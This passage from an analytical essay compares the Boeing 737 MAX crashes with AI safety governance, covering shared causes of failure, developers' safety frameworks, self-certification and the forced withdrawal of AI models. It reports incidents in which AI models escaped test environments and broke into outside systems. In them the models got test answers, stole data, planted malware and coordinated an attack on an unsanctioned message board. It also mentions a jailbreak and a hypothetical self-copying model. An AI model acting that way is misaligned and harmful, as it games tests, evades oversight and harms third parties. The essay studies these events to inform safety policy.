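Suppose someone had instead picked an airliner programme at random and found that all four barriers had failed. In the worked example, that result is 51 times as likely with the shared cause as with independence. It still would not prove that the barriers were linked, because four independent barriers that each failed 27% of the time would all fail together about as often as barriers with the shared cause. To tell linked barriers from unreliable ones, researchers would need programmes in which some barriers failed and others held. The 787 is one, since its certification missed the battery hazard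 but the FAA grounded it promptly. Researchers study such programmes less, and those where a single barrier failed quietly may leave no public record.

The documents about the MAX are more useful than the count of failures. The contract with Southwest and the 2013 minutes show how a commercial goal affected more than one barrier. They are evidence of a link, but not of its strength or of how common such links are in other programmes.

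Regulators can act on a suspected link without knowing its strength. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses a deficiency that could have affected a whole group of redundant components, it raises its estimate of the chance that they fail together. It does this because experience has shown that common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk.

In the worked example, one known failure more than triples the chance of the next. The FAA could have reasoned the same way in December 2018, when it assumed that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly to a false activation. The known design failure was a reason to ask whether the same cause had weakened the training, and to assume that more crews would respond wrongly.

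### A single target

A shared cause also gives prevention a single target. Here is how several changes would affect the worked example, where all the barriers fail in 0.512% of programmes:

| Change | All barriers fail in |
|---|---|
| Halve one barrier's failure rate everywhere | 0.256% of programmes |
| Halve the share of programmes under high pressure | 0.256% |
| Add a fifth barrier that is just as sensitive to pressure | 0.205% |
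| Add a fifth barrier that fails 10% of the time, whatever the pressure | 0.051% |
| Halve every barrier's failure rate under high pressure | 0.032% |
| Remove the high pressure entirely | 0.00004% |

Reducing the number of high-pressure programmes helps no more than improving one barrier. Reducing the effect of pressure on all four barriers in those programmes helps much more, because the four small improvements multiply. A fifth barrier is four times as effective if pressure cannot weaken it, which is a strong argument for paying and supervising safety staff separately from the people working to a deadline.

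These gains apply only to common causes, and a direct dependence between barriers would need a separate fix. The table also leaves out cost. Boeing could not remove the competition from Airbus, and a rule that relieved the pressure on every manufacturer would be hard to write. But Boeing could control some of the ways the pressure reached its engineers and pilots. In 2011 it could have refused Southwest's penalty clause on training, perhaps by accepting a smaller order or offering a larger discount, which would have given its staff less reason to play down MCAS.

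## Which parts of the comparison with AI hold?

Most writers who apply the MAX case to AI use it to illustrate one weakness, such as a manufacturer checking its own work. A stronger claim is that competition weakens several AI safeguards at once, as it partly did at Boeing. Supporting that claim requires evidence that each safeguard has weakened and that competition contributed.

### Who uses the case, and for what

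Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, come close to arguing for a common cause. They write that Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, took shortcuts and pressured inspectors, and they expect competition to push AI companies and regulators the same way. In their account, competition weakened two barriers, design and certification. But they give the case only one sentence, and no Boeing record links the reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane to competition from Airbus. The best evidence that competition weakened a barrier concerns pilot training, which they leave out.

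Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) deals only with certification. It blames the FAA for handing oversight to Boeing when the industry outgrew the agency, and proposes private regulators that governments license and AI companies pay. Clark and Hadfield suggest that if such a regulator had checked the MAX, the FAA could have set it the goal of showing that typical pilots could learn the aircraft within a day. The regulator would then have had a reason to test how pilots handled MCAS. *Frontier AI Auditing* also uses the case to argue for independent auditors. It puts Boeing's share of certification at 96% of the MAX's parts, while the Inspector General's 2016 count was 87% of certification plans. Both works treat commercial pressure as worsening a conflict of interest, but not as the main cause.

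Other publications use the case more loosely. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) draws only design lessons from MCAS, about the danger of relying on one sensor and the need to let people override a machine. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) attributes the crashes to Boeing putting profit ahead of safety, but it wrongly describes MCAS as a flaw in the autopilot. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off.

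Kroll and colleagues classify the MAX as a case of bad incentives. They put Chernobyl and the loss of the American submarine USS *Scorpion* in a separate category, "permanent rush cultures." The division is sensible, since little evidence connects Boeing's schedule to the two crashes.

Emilio Barkett and three co-authors make the fullest comparison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They set the MAX beside the space shuttle Challenger and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and find four mechanisms across the cases:

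- Production pressure makes safety work look like friction, until the people urging caution have to prove their case.
- False assurance from past success treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who could act on it, through ordinary division of labour.
- Eroded oversight sets in as a regulator and its industry grow used to cooperating.

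Barkett and colleagues see all four at today's AI developers, but competition directly drives only the first. They therefore argue that several causes tend to occur together, which is different from claiming that one cause weakens every barrier.

Some general evidence suggests that rivalry affects safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This fits Boeing, which was behind Airbus in 2011, though the experiment was a game without engineers or regulators. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity. The experts estimated about a 17% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a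 catastrophe within five years, or 10% or less if governments and companies took practical precautions.

Competition could also improve safety. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2026 that market forces would push companies to make their models safe, as Fortune reported. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a web page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the reverse, citing Boeing as a company that cut corners and is still a giant. Boeing's record partly supports both views, since the crashes cost it billions but it still has thousands of MAXs on order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the most cautious position, that competition may affect testing, safety margins and release dates, and that researchers have to establish each effect in its own setting.

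### Testing before release

AI's closest counterpart to Boeing's hazard analysis is the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will add if it finds them.

The incentive to test less is clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful one. There is less evidence that companies have actually shortened their tests. A forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, says that outside evaluators get days instead of months with a new model, but a post is weak support for a claim about a whole industry.

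There is better evidence that developers have narrowed what their tests must establish. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped both the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. OpenAI added a footnote saying that a model derived from one below its danger threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, which looks a lot like certifying the MAX under an amended version of the 737's existing type certificate.

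Fast development can also make a test's results out of date, even when nobody skips the test. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported that quick tests could no longer show whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic's next step counts against the comparison with Boeing. It could not rule the danger out, so it treated the models as dangerous and switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost. Boeing had similarly unclear evidence in 2012, when the test pilot took ten seconds to react, but it kept the milder hazard rating.

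AI companies' safety frameworks contain the most direct link between safety decisions and competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let each company judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic's clause said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous ability without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. DeepMind later added a similar provision. Like Boeing's contract with Southwest, these clauses put a commercial rival and a safety decision in one document. The reasoning is respectable, since one company's caution achieves less if the danger already exists elsewhere. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026 partly to prepare for a world in which careful developers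 pause and careless ones carry on, a situation that the policy says "has not yet arisen".

### What users and regulators learn

Pilots did not know about MCAS, and the FAA's oversight office did not know it had been redesigned. For AI, the best measurements are of what developers disclose when they change their own rules.

Zhu checked each material change to a framework against the developer's own account of the revision. For 30% of changes, the account did not mention the subject, and for another 34% it named the general area but not what had changed. Elon Musk's company xAI published no account of its revisions. California law requires large developers to justify material changes, and the European Union's code of practice for AI requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every change.

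Zhu also found that developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Structural secrecy does not explain this difference well, because it would hide both kinds of change equally. The difference fits better with companies publicizing the commitments they strengthen more than those they weaken. But it almost disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure (33% against 30%), so the finding depends on how much detail readers should get. Zhu does not infer intent. The 2013 Boeing minutes recorded the reason for downplaying MCAS, and no comparable document has come out of an AI company.

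Some AI developers also disclose a great deal. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of the seven revisions to its safety policy, though not of the largest, and it explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally. If Boeing had given the FAA a marked-up certification plan, the agency would have learned about the second version of MCAS.

The comparison with pilots is weaker. A pilot needed to know about MCAS to survive its failure, whereas few chatbot users need to read a safety framework. The closer parallel is what Kroll and colleagues call "kick the can", in which designers leave the hard decisions to the people who operate a system and blame them when it fails. Their AI example is a nurse who must catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. The MAX could have been another example, because a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a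 trained pilot was part of the system.

### Developers assessing their own models

Barkett and colleagues describe AI oversight as the same self-certification that helped cause the MAX crashes, but in one respect AI developers face less outside control than Boeing did. Boeing's representatives applied rules that the FAA had written, and the MAX needed the FAA's certificate. AI developers mostly write their own standards, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

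AI developers guarantee outsiders little say. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 developers, and all 12 got zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on letting others repeat their tests, but both kept the right to decide whether to allow it. The scores cover only written promises, and a company may do more than it has promised. However, 10 of the 12 scored at least half marks for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

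In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

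This arrangement has almost the opposite faults to delegated certification. The FAA had published rules and nearly five years to examine the MAX, but its staff lacked the crucial facts about MCAS. The American government can now see a model early and has shown that it can stop one, but it has at most a month to examine it. According to The Information, the government was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the government favoured its maker.

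In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something firmer, a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside Boeing might have heard about the MCAS redesign in time. But Boeing already had authorized representatives among its engineers, and they answered to its managers and had no duty to pass on doubts. To avoid the same weakness, evaluators inside AI laboratories would need a different employer and a duty to report doubts.

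It also matters who pays the evaluators. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, switched in the 1970s from charging investors to charging the borrowers they rated. Clark and Hadfield treat them as a warning for their own proposal. After mistakes damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Evaluators who compete for AI companies' business could come under the same competitive pressure as the companies. Anthropic's current policy has this weakness, since it requires outside review of its risk reports in certain cases but lets Anthropic appoint the reviewers. In February 2026 the company said none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running pilots.

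Stronger outside control also faces objections. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. In the FAA's case, the phrase meant going easy on Boeing, but a large company can also gain from strict rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Independence is not enough either, since the FAA missed the MCAS redesign while it still had the final say on the safety analyses. AI evaluators could easily miss important changes too, because the knowledge needed to judge the most advanced systems builds up inside the companies that make them, as Barkett and colleagues point out.

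### The first incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time.

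Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these break-ins only because the companies chose to reveal them. They add that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a newly discovered fault was ready to fly. This somewhat overstates the outside checks on Boeing, which decided by itself in 2017 that the missing AOA Disagree alert was harmless. Freedman and Hadfield are right, though, that after a crash, investigators have legal powers and a flight recorder to read, while an AI developer may be the only one holding the logs.

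They want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license independent organisations to check developers' safety frameworks. These organisations would closely resemble the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2020.

Still, this is the barrier where the AI companies compare most favorably with Boeing. One company's disclosure led a direct competitor to look for the same problem and publish its findings, the opposite of what a simple theory of racing predicts. METR, an independent evaluator, also examined the first case within weeks and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Boeing did not name MCAS to airlines until 12 days after the Lion Air crash.

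But disclosure is only the first step in a response. By December 2018 Boeing and the FAA knew what had happened to Lion Air 610 and were working on a fix, and the second crash happened because they let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

### Do safety policies follow new evidence or rivals' releases?

Safety barriers can be weak for reasons other than competition, and Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test whether competition weakened them. A company that is learning should revise its safety policy after it gets new safety information, making its thresholds clearer or stricter. A company that is drifting should revise it after competitive events, such as a rival's release, loosening the wording and entrenching clauses about competitors. Since developers publish successive versions of their policies, researchers could code the changes and compare their dates with both kinds of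 event.

Zhu, who discussed the project with Barkett at an early stage, has done the closest thing to the first half of this. The study traced 12 revisions by seven developers, leaving out the ones that Anthropic had published in marked-up form. These are its counts, added up by developer:

| Developer (revisions) | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2) | 103 | 14 | 48 |
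| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft (1) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver (1) | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, as we would expect from drift. But this figure excludes new commitments, and if those count as improvements, just under half of all changes were weakenings. The true share is probably somewhere between the two, since a vague new promise may not make up for a firm old one. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding, including of Anthropic's own policies, and no other person independently checked Zhu's judgements.

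The study did not compare the dates of revisions with rivals' releases, so the half of the test that would separate learning from competition has not been done. It will be hard to do, because Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds for its February 2026 revision, the largest in the set. It said it had learned that its thresholds were too ambiguous to settle whether a model had crossed them, but it also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive, discussing the decision to drop the promise to pause, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". However, an employee writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that the policy had always allowed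 for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. If so, the promise depended on competitors' behaviour from the start, and the later effect of competition is not a clear case of drift.

Dates would be a poor guide to whether competition caused a revision, because leading developers release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's release. Researchers would need to show that revisions cluster after releases more than they would by chance. They would also need to decide how to treat a rival's release that reveals a new danger, since it both adds competitive pressure and provides safety information.

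Boeing's history also suggests a problem with judging safety changes by their stated reasons. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, two months after Airbus delivered its first A320neo, but it did so in response to what its test pilots had found. Judged by that reason, the most dangerous change to the system would have counted as learning from tests rather than as a response to competition.

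## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

After the second MAX crash, regulators took every MAX out of service within three days. The FAA did not let the aircraft carry passengers again until Boeing had redesigned its software and airlines had retrained their pilots. Nobody has yet had to withdraw an AI system in this way after a disaster, and withdrawing some systems may be impossible. Several other differences favour AI, though, and a few could favour either side.

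### Grounding and redesign

China, whose airlines flew 97 MAXs, grounded the aircraft first, but FlightGlobal wrote that other countries could still just about dismiss the decision as politics. The European Union's aviation agency acted on 12 March 2019 and Canada early the next day, which left the FAA as the main holdout. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, had just said that the agency had no basis for grounding the aircraft. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA reversed itself a day later, after President Trump called for an emergency order. Elwell cited new evidence from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, which resembled that of Lion Air 610. Boeing had recommended suspending all 371 MAXs while insisting it was confident in them, and at least 42 countries had already acted, according to AVweb's *U.S.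 Grounds 737 MAX*.

The FAA knew the MAX best but was the last major regulator to ground it. Other regulators did not need its permission, because each country controls its own airspace.

Larcker and Tayan report that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, expected a software fix to return the MAX to service within a few months. The return took 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the work done in that time. Boeing made MCAS compare the two vanes and also rebuilt the software to use both flight control computers at once. Until August 2020, the FAA tested how the new design handled failures. It tested pilots' workload with crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico, whereas Boeing's original tests of an MCAS failure had relied on test pilots. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe joined the FAA in trying out the training on pilots from around the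 world.

A separate technical board reviewed Boeing's changes. Its members came from NASA, the Air Force, the FAA and a Transportation Department research centre, and none had taken part in the original certification. Stephen Dickson, by then the head of the FAA, took the new training, including the simulator, and flew the aircraft for two hours before lifting the grounding on 18 November 2020. The FAA also decided to inspect each new MAX built since the grounding and issue its airworthiness certificate itself, instead of leaving this to Boeing's representatives.

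The grounding also changed the effect of commercial pressure. Until 2017, competition with Airbus had favoured fewer changes and less scrutiny. Once Boeing could not deliver a MAX without the FAA's approval, the quickest way back to revenue was to give the FAA the evidence it wanted. An AI developer with one withdrawn model could keep selling its others, so a withdrawal would put less pressure on it.

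### What the crashes cost Boeing

Boeing paid airlines $8.3 billion, lost orders, and faced a criminal case that lasted more than five years. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed an agreement to defer the prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility. A judge later found that the department had broken the law by not consulting the victims' families first. According to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling on the families' challenge, the department had wrongly believed that the families did not count as crime victims.

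The Justice Department's public log of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that in May 2024, four months after the door-plug blowout, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. That July the two sides proposed a plea agreement, which the court rejected in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and in November Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge at its request. O'Connor said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety but that he had no authority to reject it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2026 that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal either, and in May it refused a rehearing, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

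Under the final deal Boeing must pay or invest another $1.1 billion for fines, compensation for families and its own safety and quality work. It may also choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). Together with the compensation to airlines, that comes to more than $9 billion before lost sales and civil damages. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). That month Boeing also admitted in open court that it was 100% responsible for that crash. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in it, heard the admission in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

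No court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees of a crime over the crashes. Aviation's system corrected the aircraft much better than it corrected the company, so its handling of the aircraft is the better model for AI. The prosecution and the first forced withdrawal of an AI model both depended almost entirely on the discretion of the executive branch.

### Withdrawing an AI model

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

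The order came after a third party reported that it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exploited a few minor, known weaknesses and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the same method worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog gave reasons to doubt that export law covers a model that people only use remotely. One reason was that the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as releasing something. About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list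 of trusted partners use Mythos again. His letter did little to settle the wider questions about such a blunt tool, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July after the government relaxed the controls, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The episode is partly reassuring because a government took two of the world's leading models offline on the day it gave the order, without waiting for an accident. This worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't shut it down this way, because anyone may have kept a copy. A private model could also become impossible to recall if someone stole it or it copied itself to other computers. By contrast, nobody could have kept flying a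 MAX in secret, because every one had a registered owner and needed a runway.

The power to withdraw an AI model is also more concentrated than the power to ground an aircraft. In 2019 dozens of countries grounded the MAX without waiting for the United States, which left the FAA isolated. A foreign government can block an American AI service in its own country, but it probably cannot make the company switch the model off everywhere. If the American government had decided in June that the models were safe, other countries could have done much less than they did about the MAX.

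The FAA gave public reasons for the grounding, invited comments on the design changes and set out what airlines had to do before they could fly the MAX again. Anthropic's models returned in under three weeks without a comparable public list of repairs. The models may not have needed repairs, since the company described the reported fault as minor. But outsiders cannot use the case to work out what a developer would have to fix after a serious fault. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

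A bigger worry is that a first AI disaster might leave no chance to correct the mistake. The FAA and Boeing did not ground the MAX in the 132 days between its two crashes. They could still do so after the second, because a crash kills the people on one aircraft but leaves the regulators, the manufacturer and the rest of the fleet intact.

Many AI accidents would probably be like the MAX crashes in that people could investigate them and learn from them. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did limited damage, and both companies had time to investigate. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* warns, however, that a large enough failure might be impossible to recover from or to explain afterwards, so nobody could learn from it as regulators learned from the MAX. Nobody knows how likely such a failure is, but the possibility makes relying mainly on disasters for lessons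 more worrying in AI than in aviation.

### Failure targets and flight hours

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for manufacturers, such as one in 10 million for "hazardous" failures, while AI developers' safety frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities in words.

The target did not protect the MAX, but because it was a number, the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find the wrong step in Boeing's calculation. A judgement that a model "does not substantially help" an attacker is much harder to check this way.

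Experience alone could not have shown that the MAX met such a target. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million an hour therefore takes about 30 million hours without a failure. The 371 MAXs in service at the grounding, flying ten hours a day each, would have needed 22 years:

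30,000,000 / (371 × 10 × 365) ≈ 22

Aviation gets round this by analysing each component and using records from earlier aircraft with similar parts. Anyone who works in the aviation system can also report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the reports for early signs of trouble, according to the University of North Dakota (2025). The university puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than one in 98 million.

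AI developers can estimate how often a system will fail more easily than aircraft makers can, because they can run a model millions of times before releasing it. The estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, however, and Boeing's simulator tests of an MCAS failure did not. AI developers are also less able to list every situation in advance, because people use one model for almost anything. They replace their models too often to build up long track records, and a good record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

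*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares AI safety frameworks with the safety engineering behind aircraft flight controls. Its first question is "What is the system?" For MCAS, the answer was a short list of inputs, one output and the conditions under which it acted, but a general-purpose AI model has no such list.

That also makes AI faults harder to trace. Investigators traced the Lion Air crash to a vane, a repair shop and a missing page in a manual. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are more diffuse than physical faults, and that researchers often cannot tell a worrying anomaly from normal behaviour. For example, the method behind the June jailbreak looked much like an everyday programming request.

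The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* argues that AI can borrow from how nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation manage risk instead of starting again. This is sensible advice, but a young industry can copy a rule much faster than it can gather the data behind it. AI is in a clearly worse position than Boeing was on standards and evidence.

### Who suffers from an accident

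Passengers and airlines can avoid an aircraft they do not trust, so a manufacturer has good commercial reasons to prevent crashes. A crash also hurts the manufacturer's competitors. Guillaume Faury, Airbus's chief executive, said in 2019 that the MAX crisis was "not good for aviation". Airbus and Boeing both depend on public trust in flying and rarely compete on safety, according to *Why Airbus isn't pouncing on Boeing's 737 MAX turmoil* (Dawn, 2019, reprinted from Reuters).

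Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI and safety in aviation found little evidence of a race to the bottom, in which competitors keep lowering their safety standards to match one another. The MAX challenges that finding but does not clearly refute it. Boeing weakened some of its safeguards while trying to catch up with Airbus, but nothing suggests that Airbus weakened its own in return, and regulators demanded more of Boeing after the crashes. A single manufacturer cutting corners under pressure can cause deaths without being part of a race to the bottom. The MAX case is therefore not enough to predict a general fall in AI safety standards.

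AI developers have some of the same incentives. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm outsiders. Customers who get hurt stop buying, so the market does some of a regulator's work. Trout's AI example is hallucination, where a chatbot presents invented claims as facts. Hallucination puts off buyers such as banks, so a company that cured it would gain a large advantage. Competition should improve safety for faults like this.

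An airliner crash mostly kills people who bought a ticket, and Trout classes a crash due to a manufacturing defect as harm to customers. The AI accidents that experts fear most would mostly harm people who are not customers. Trout's example of harm to outsiders is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before its developer stops it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested at the time. Outsiders have no purchases to withhold, and the accidents experts fear most are rare and uncertain, so a company gains little in the market by preventing them.

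Shared reputation might fill the gap, as it did for Airbus. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators realised that one company's carelessness could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them, and a mutual insurer that will not cover a plant whose owner is not a member. Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, but it took an accident to produce it. Until then each operator could cut its own spending on safety and rely on the good name of the rest. Trout sees the beginnings of something similar in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, though with a very long way to go. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and one of the paper's proposals is to make such insurance compulsory, but the distinction between customers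 and outsiders does not depend on that.)

Safety incentives are therefore about as good for AI as for aircraft when a fault hurts the people who pay for the product, but worse for AI when it hurts anyone else.

### Two manufacturers and many developers

Boeing was an established company defending its customers in a market with one serious competitor, where rivalry has limits. Dawn's article describes a "wave of poker-faced satisfaction" at Airbus's headquarters when Boeing launched the MAX. Airbus had feared that Boeing would develop an all-new aircraft, which would have forced Airbus to pay for one of its own. If either company fell far behind, it would lose the sales volume that keeps its costs down and might start a price war that would hurt both. Industry insiders told Reuters that these forces tend to keep the two companies' strategies in line.

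AI has more developers than the airliner market has major manufacturers, and many of them expect to gain far more from being first. Trout points out that the heads of the leading companies describe advanced AI as a technology that could remake civilisation or end it. If Boeing lost to Airbus, it faced a smaller share of a profitable market. A company that believes the winner will shape the future has a stronger reason to accept risks, whether or not the belief is correct.

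The number of developers matters even if all of them mean well. Suppose that each one independently has a 2% chance of mistakenly releasing something disastrous:

- With two developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98² = 4%.
- With ten, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

Trout relates this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance of a harmful mistake rises with the number of people who can each act alone. A shared cause makes it more likely that several safety barriers fail together, but here it makes a harmful mistake less likely. If the developers tended to make the same mistakes at the same time, their errors would overlap, and the chance that at least one of them made a mistake would be lower than 18%. The danger from many developers therefore comes mostly from the most careless one, and the average standard of care is a poor measure of it.

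Financial weakness adds to the problem. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company's care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A company whose main risk is an accident may take more care than society needs, while one whose main risk is poor sales takes too little. In 2025 Trout put many AI startups in the second group, because they were making large losses and had to keep growing to retain investors. The biggest developers have grown a great deal since then, so this now applies more to smaller ones. Boeing was losing money on the 787, but it was never close to failing while it could sell 737s.

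More competitors also bring some advantages. In 2019 Airbus had little room to raise production, so airlines that had lost faith in Boeing could not easily switch to Airbus. A business can often change its AI supplier in days, so a developer that hurts its customers can lose them quickly. But a developer that delays a release for more tests can also lose customers this way.

Rivalry between states has no close parallel in the MAX case. China's airlines were important customers for Boeing, and China's regulator was the first to ground the MAX, yet Chinese experts then worked with the FAA's on the Joint Authorities Technical Review. This was possible because neither country wanted unsafe airliners or saw the MAX as a weapon. Governments that treat AI as a source of military power have less reason to let foreign inspectors examine it, and none of them can halt another's secret programme. Barkett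 and colleagues concede that they partly conflate companies and states, although the two have very different incentives.

Together, these differences make competition in AI more dangerous than competition between Boeing and Airbus, mainly because the prizes look larger and a single careless developer matters more. They also make the MAX weaker evidence about AI, because the behavior of two cautious incumbents competing on fuel costs is a poor guide to how governments and startups will behave when they think much more is at stake.

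### Talking about the race

Boeing's managers did not publicly warn that the race with Airbus might endanger passengers, whereas AI leaders often warn publicly that competition in their own industry might be dangerous. On 10 June 2026, two days before the order against Anthropic, Amodei called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates research, according to Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed.

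Barkett and colleagues count the AI field's openness about safety as a limit of their comparison. AI safety is a recognised field, the main developers employ large safety teams, and researchers have published widely on how oversight can fail. NASA and Boeing had nothing comparable at a similar stage. But they add that talking about safety is part of some developers' commercial identity, and that awareness does not help if the organisation stays the same.

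At Boeing, Forkner knew how the training goal was affecting the checklists, and Pierson warned his managers about the factory, but neither the knowledge nor the warning changed what the company did. At the AI companies, the warnings come from chief executives, which is an improvement because they can act on their own concerns. But each of them can also say that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone worse. Someone who takes the danger seriously may therefore conclude that careful companies need to move faster.

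Open discussion of the risks makes the AI case somewhat less worrying, because governments have been warned. Its value depends on whether it leads to rules that bind all competitors at once. Nobody at Boeing was asking Congress for such rules before the MAX crashes, so the case doesn't show whether requests from an industry succeed.

### A hazard that could defeat its own safeguards

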